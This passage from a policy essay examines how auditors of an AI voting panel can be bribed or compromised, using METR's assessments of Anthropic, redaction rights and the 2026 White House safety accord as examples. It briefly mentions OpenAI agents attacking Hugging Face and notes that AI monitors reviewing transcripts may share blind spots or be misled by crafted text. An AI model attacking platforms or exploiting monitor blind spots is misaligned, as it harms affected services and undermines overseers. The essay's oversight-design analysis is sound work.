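The software company could also bribe the auditor to overlook the bribes it paid to operators. The company can see from the auditor's published opinion whether the auditor did as agreed, so the smallest bribe that works equals what the auditor would lose by lying. Bribing one auditor may cost less than bribing three operators, but the company still needs the operators' votes.

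An auditor can also lose its independence without taking a bribe. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

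Some of METR's arrangements answer part of this criticism. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. But the assessment used the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people, and even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be agreeable if it wants to be invited back.

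The company under review can also limit what the auditor publishes. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In the assessment that followed in November, it could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster.

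METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An AI panel's auditor should have at least this right. The auditor could then warn readers that "one finding depends on evidence we cannot publish" without revealing any model's vote.

The same problem will soon affect more companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have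 no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company will hire its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid conclusions that might lose it the job.

A government agency or an independent board could appoint the panel's auditor instead, for a fixed term and with a budget that the operators do not control. This would make it harder for an operator to punish the auditor for a critical report, but the agency or board could still choose someone compliant.

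Cotra proposes judging evaluators by the evidence and methods they publish, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's report on an attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code. An auditor of an AI panel could publish its tests, error rates and reasons without revealing how each model voted.

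The panel could also plant known faults in the records to see whether the auditor reports them. If it planted ten, a careless auditor who misses half of all faults would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding them all. This test would not catch an auditor who had taken money to ignore one particular case, because that auditor could still report every planted fault.

A second auditor would help with that case, since the buyer would have to silence both, but either auditor might leak the votes to the buyer. If each auditor independently has a 5% chance of leaking, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five will. The panel can split the decryption key so that several auditors must cooperate to read any vote. This reduces the risk of leaks but lets corrupt auditors block an investigation by refusing to help. Requiring three of five auditors to cooperate would be a reasonable compromise,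 because it would take three corrupt auditors either to read the votes secretly or to prevent the others from reading them.

Auditors will probably also need AI models to read the records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and used its own model, Claude, to review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. An auditor who relied on the same model as the panel might share its blind spots, and text written to mislead the panel could also mislead the auditor. Using a different model and having people read a random sample of the records it cleared would reduce these risks.
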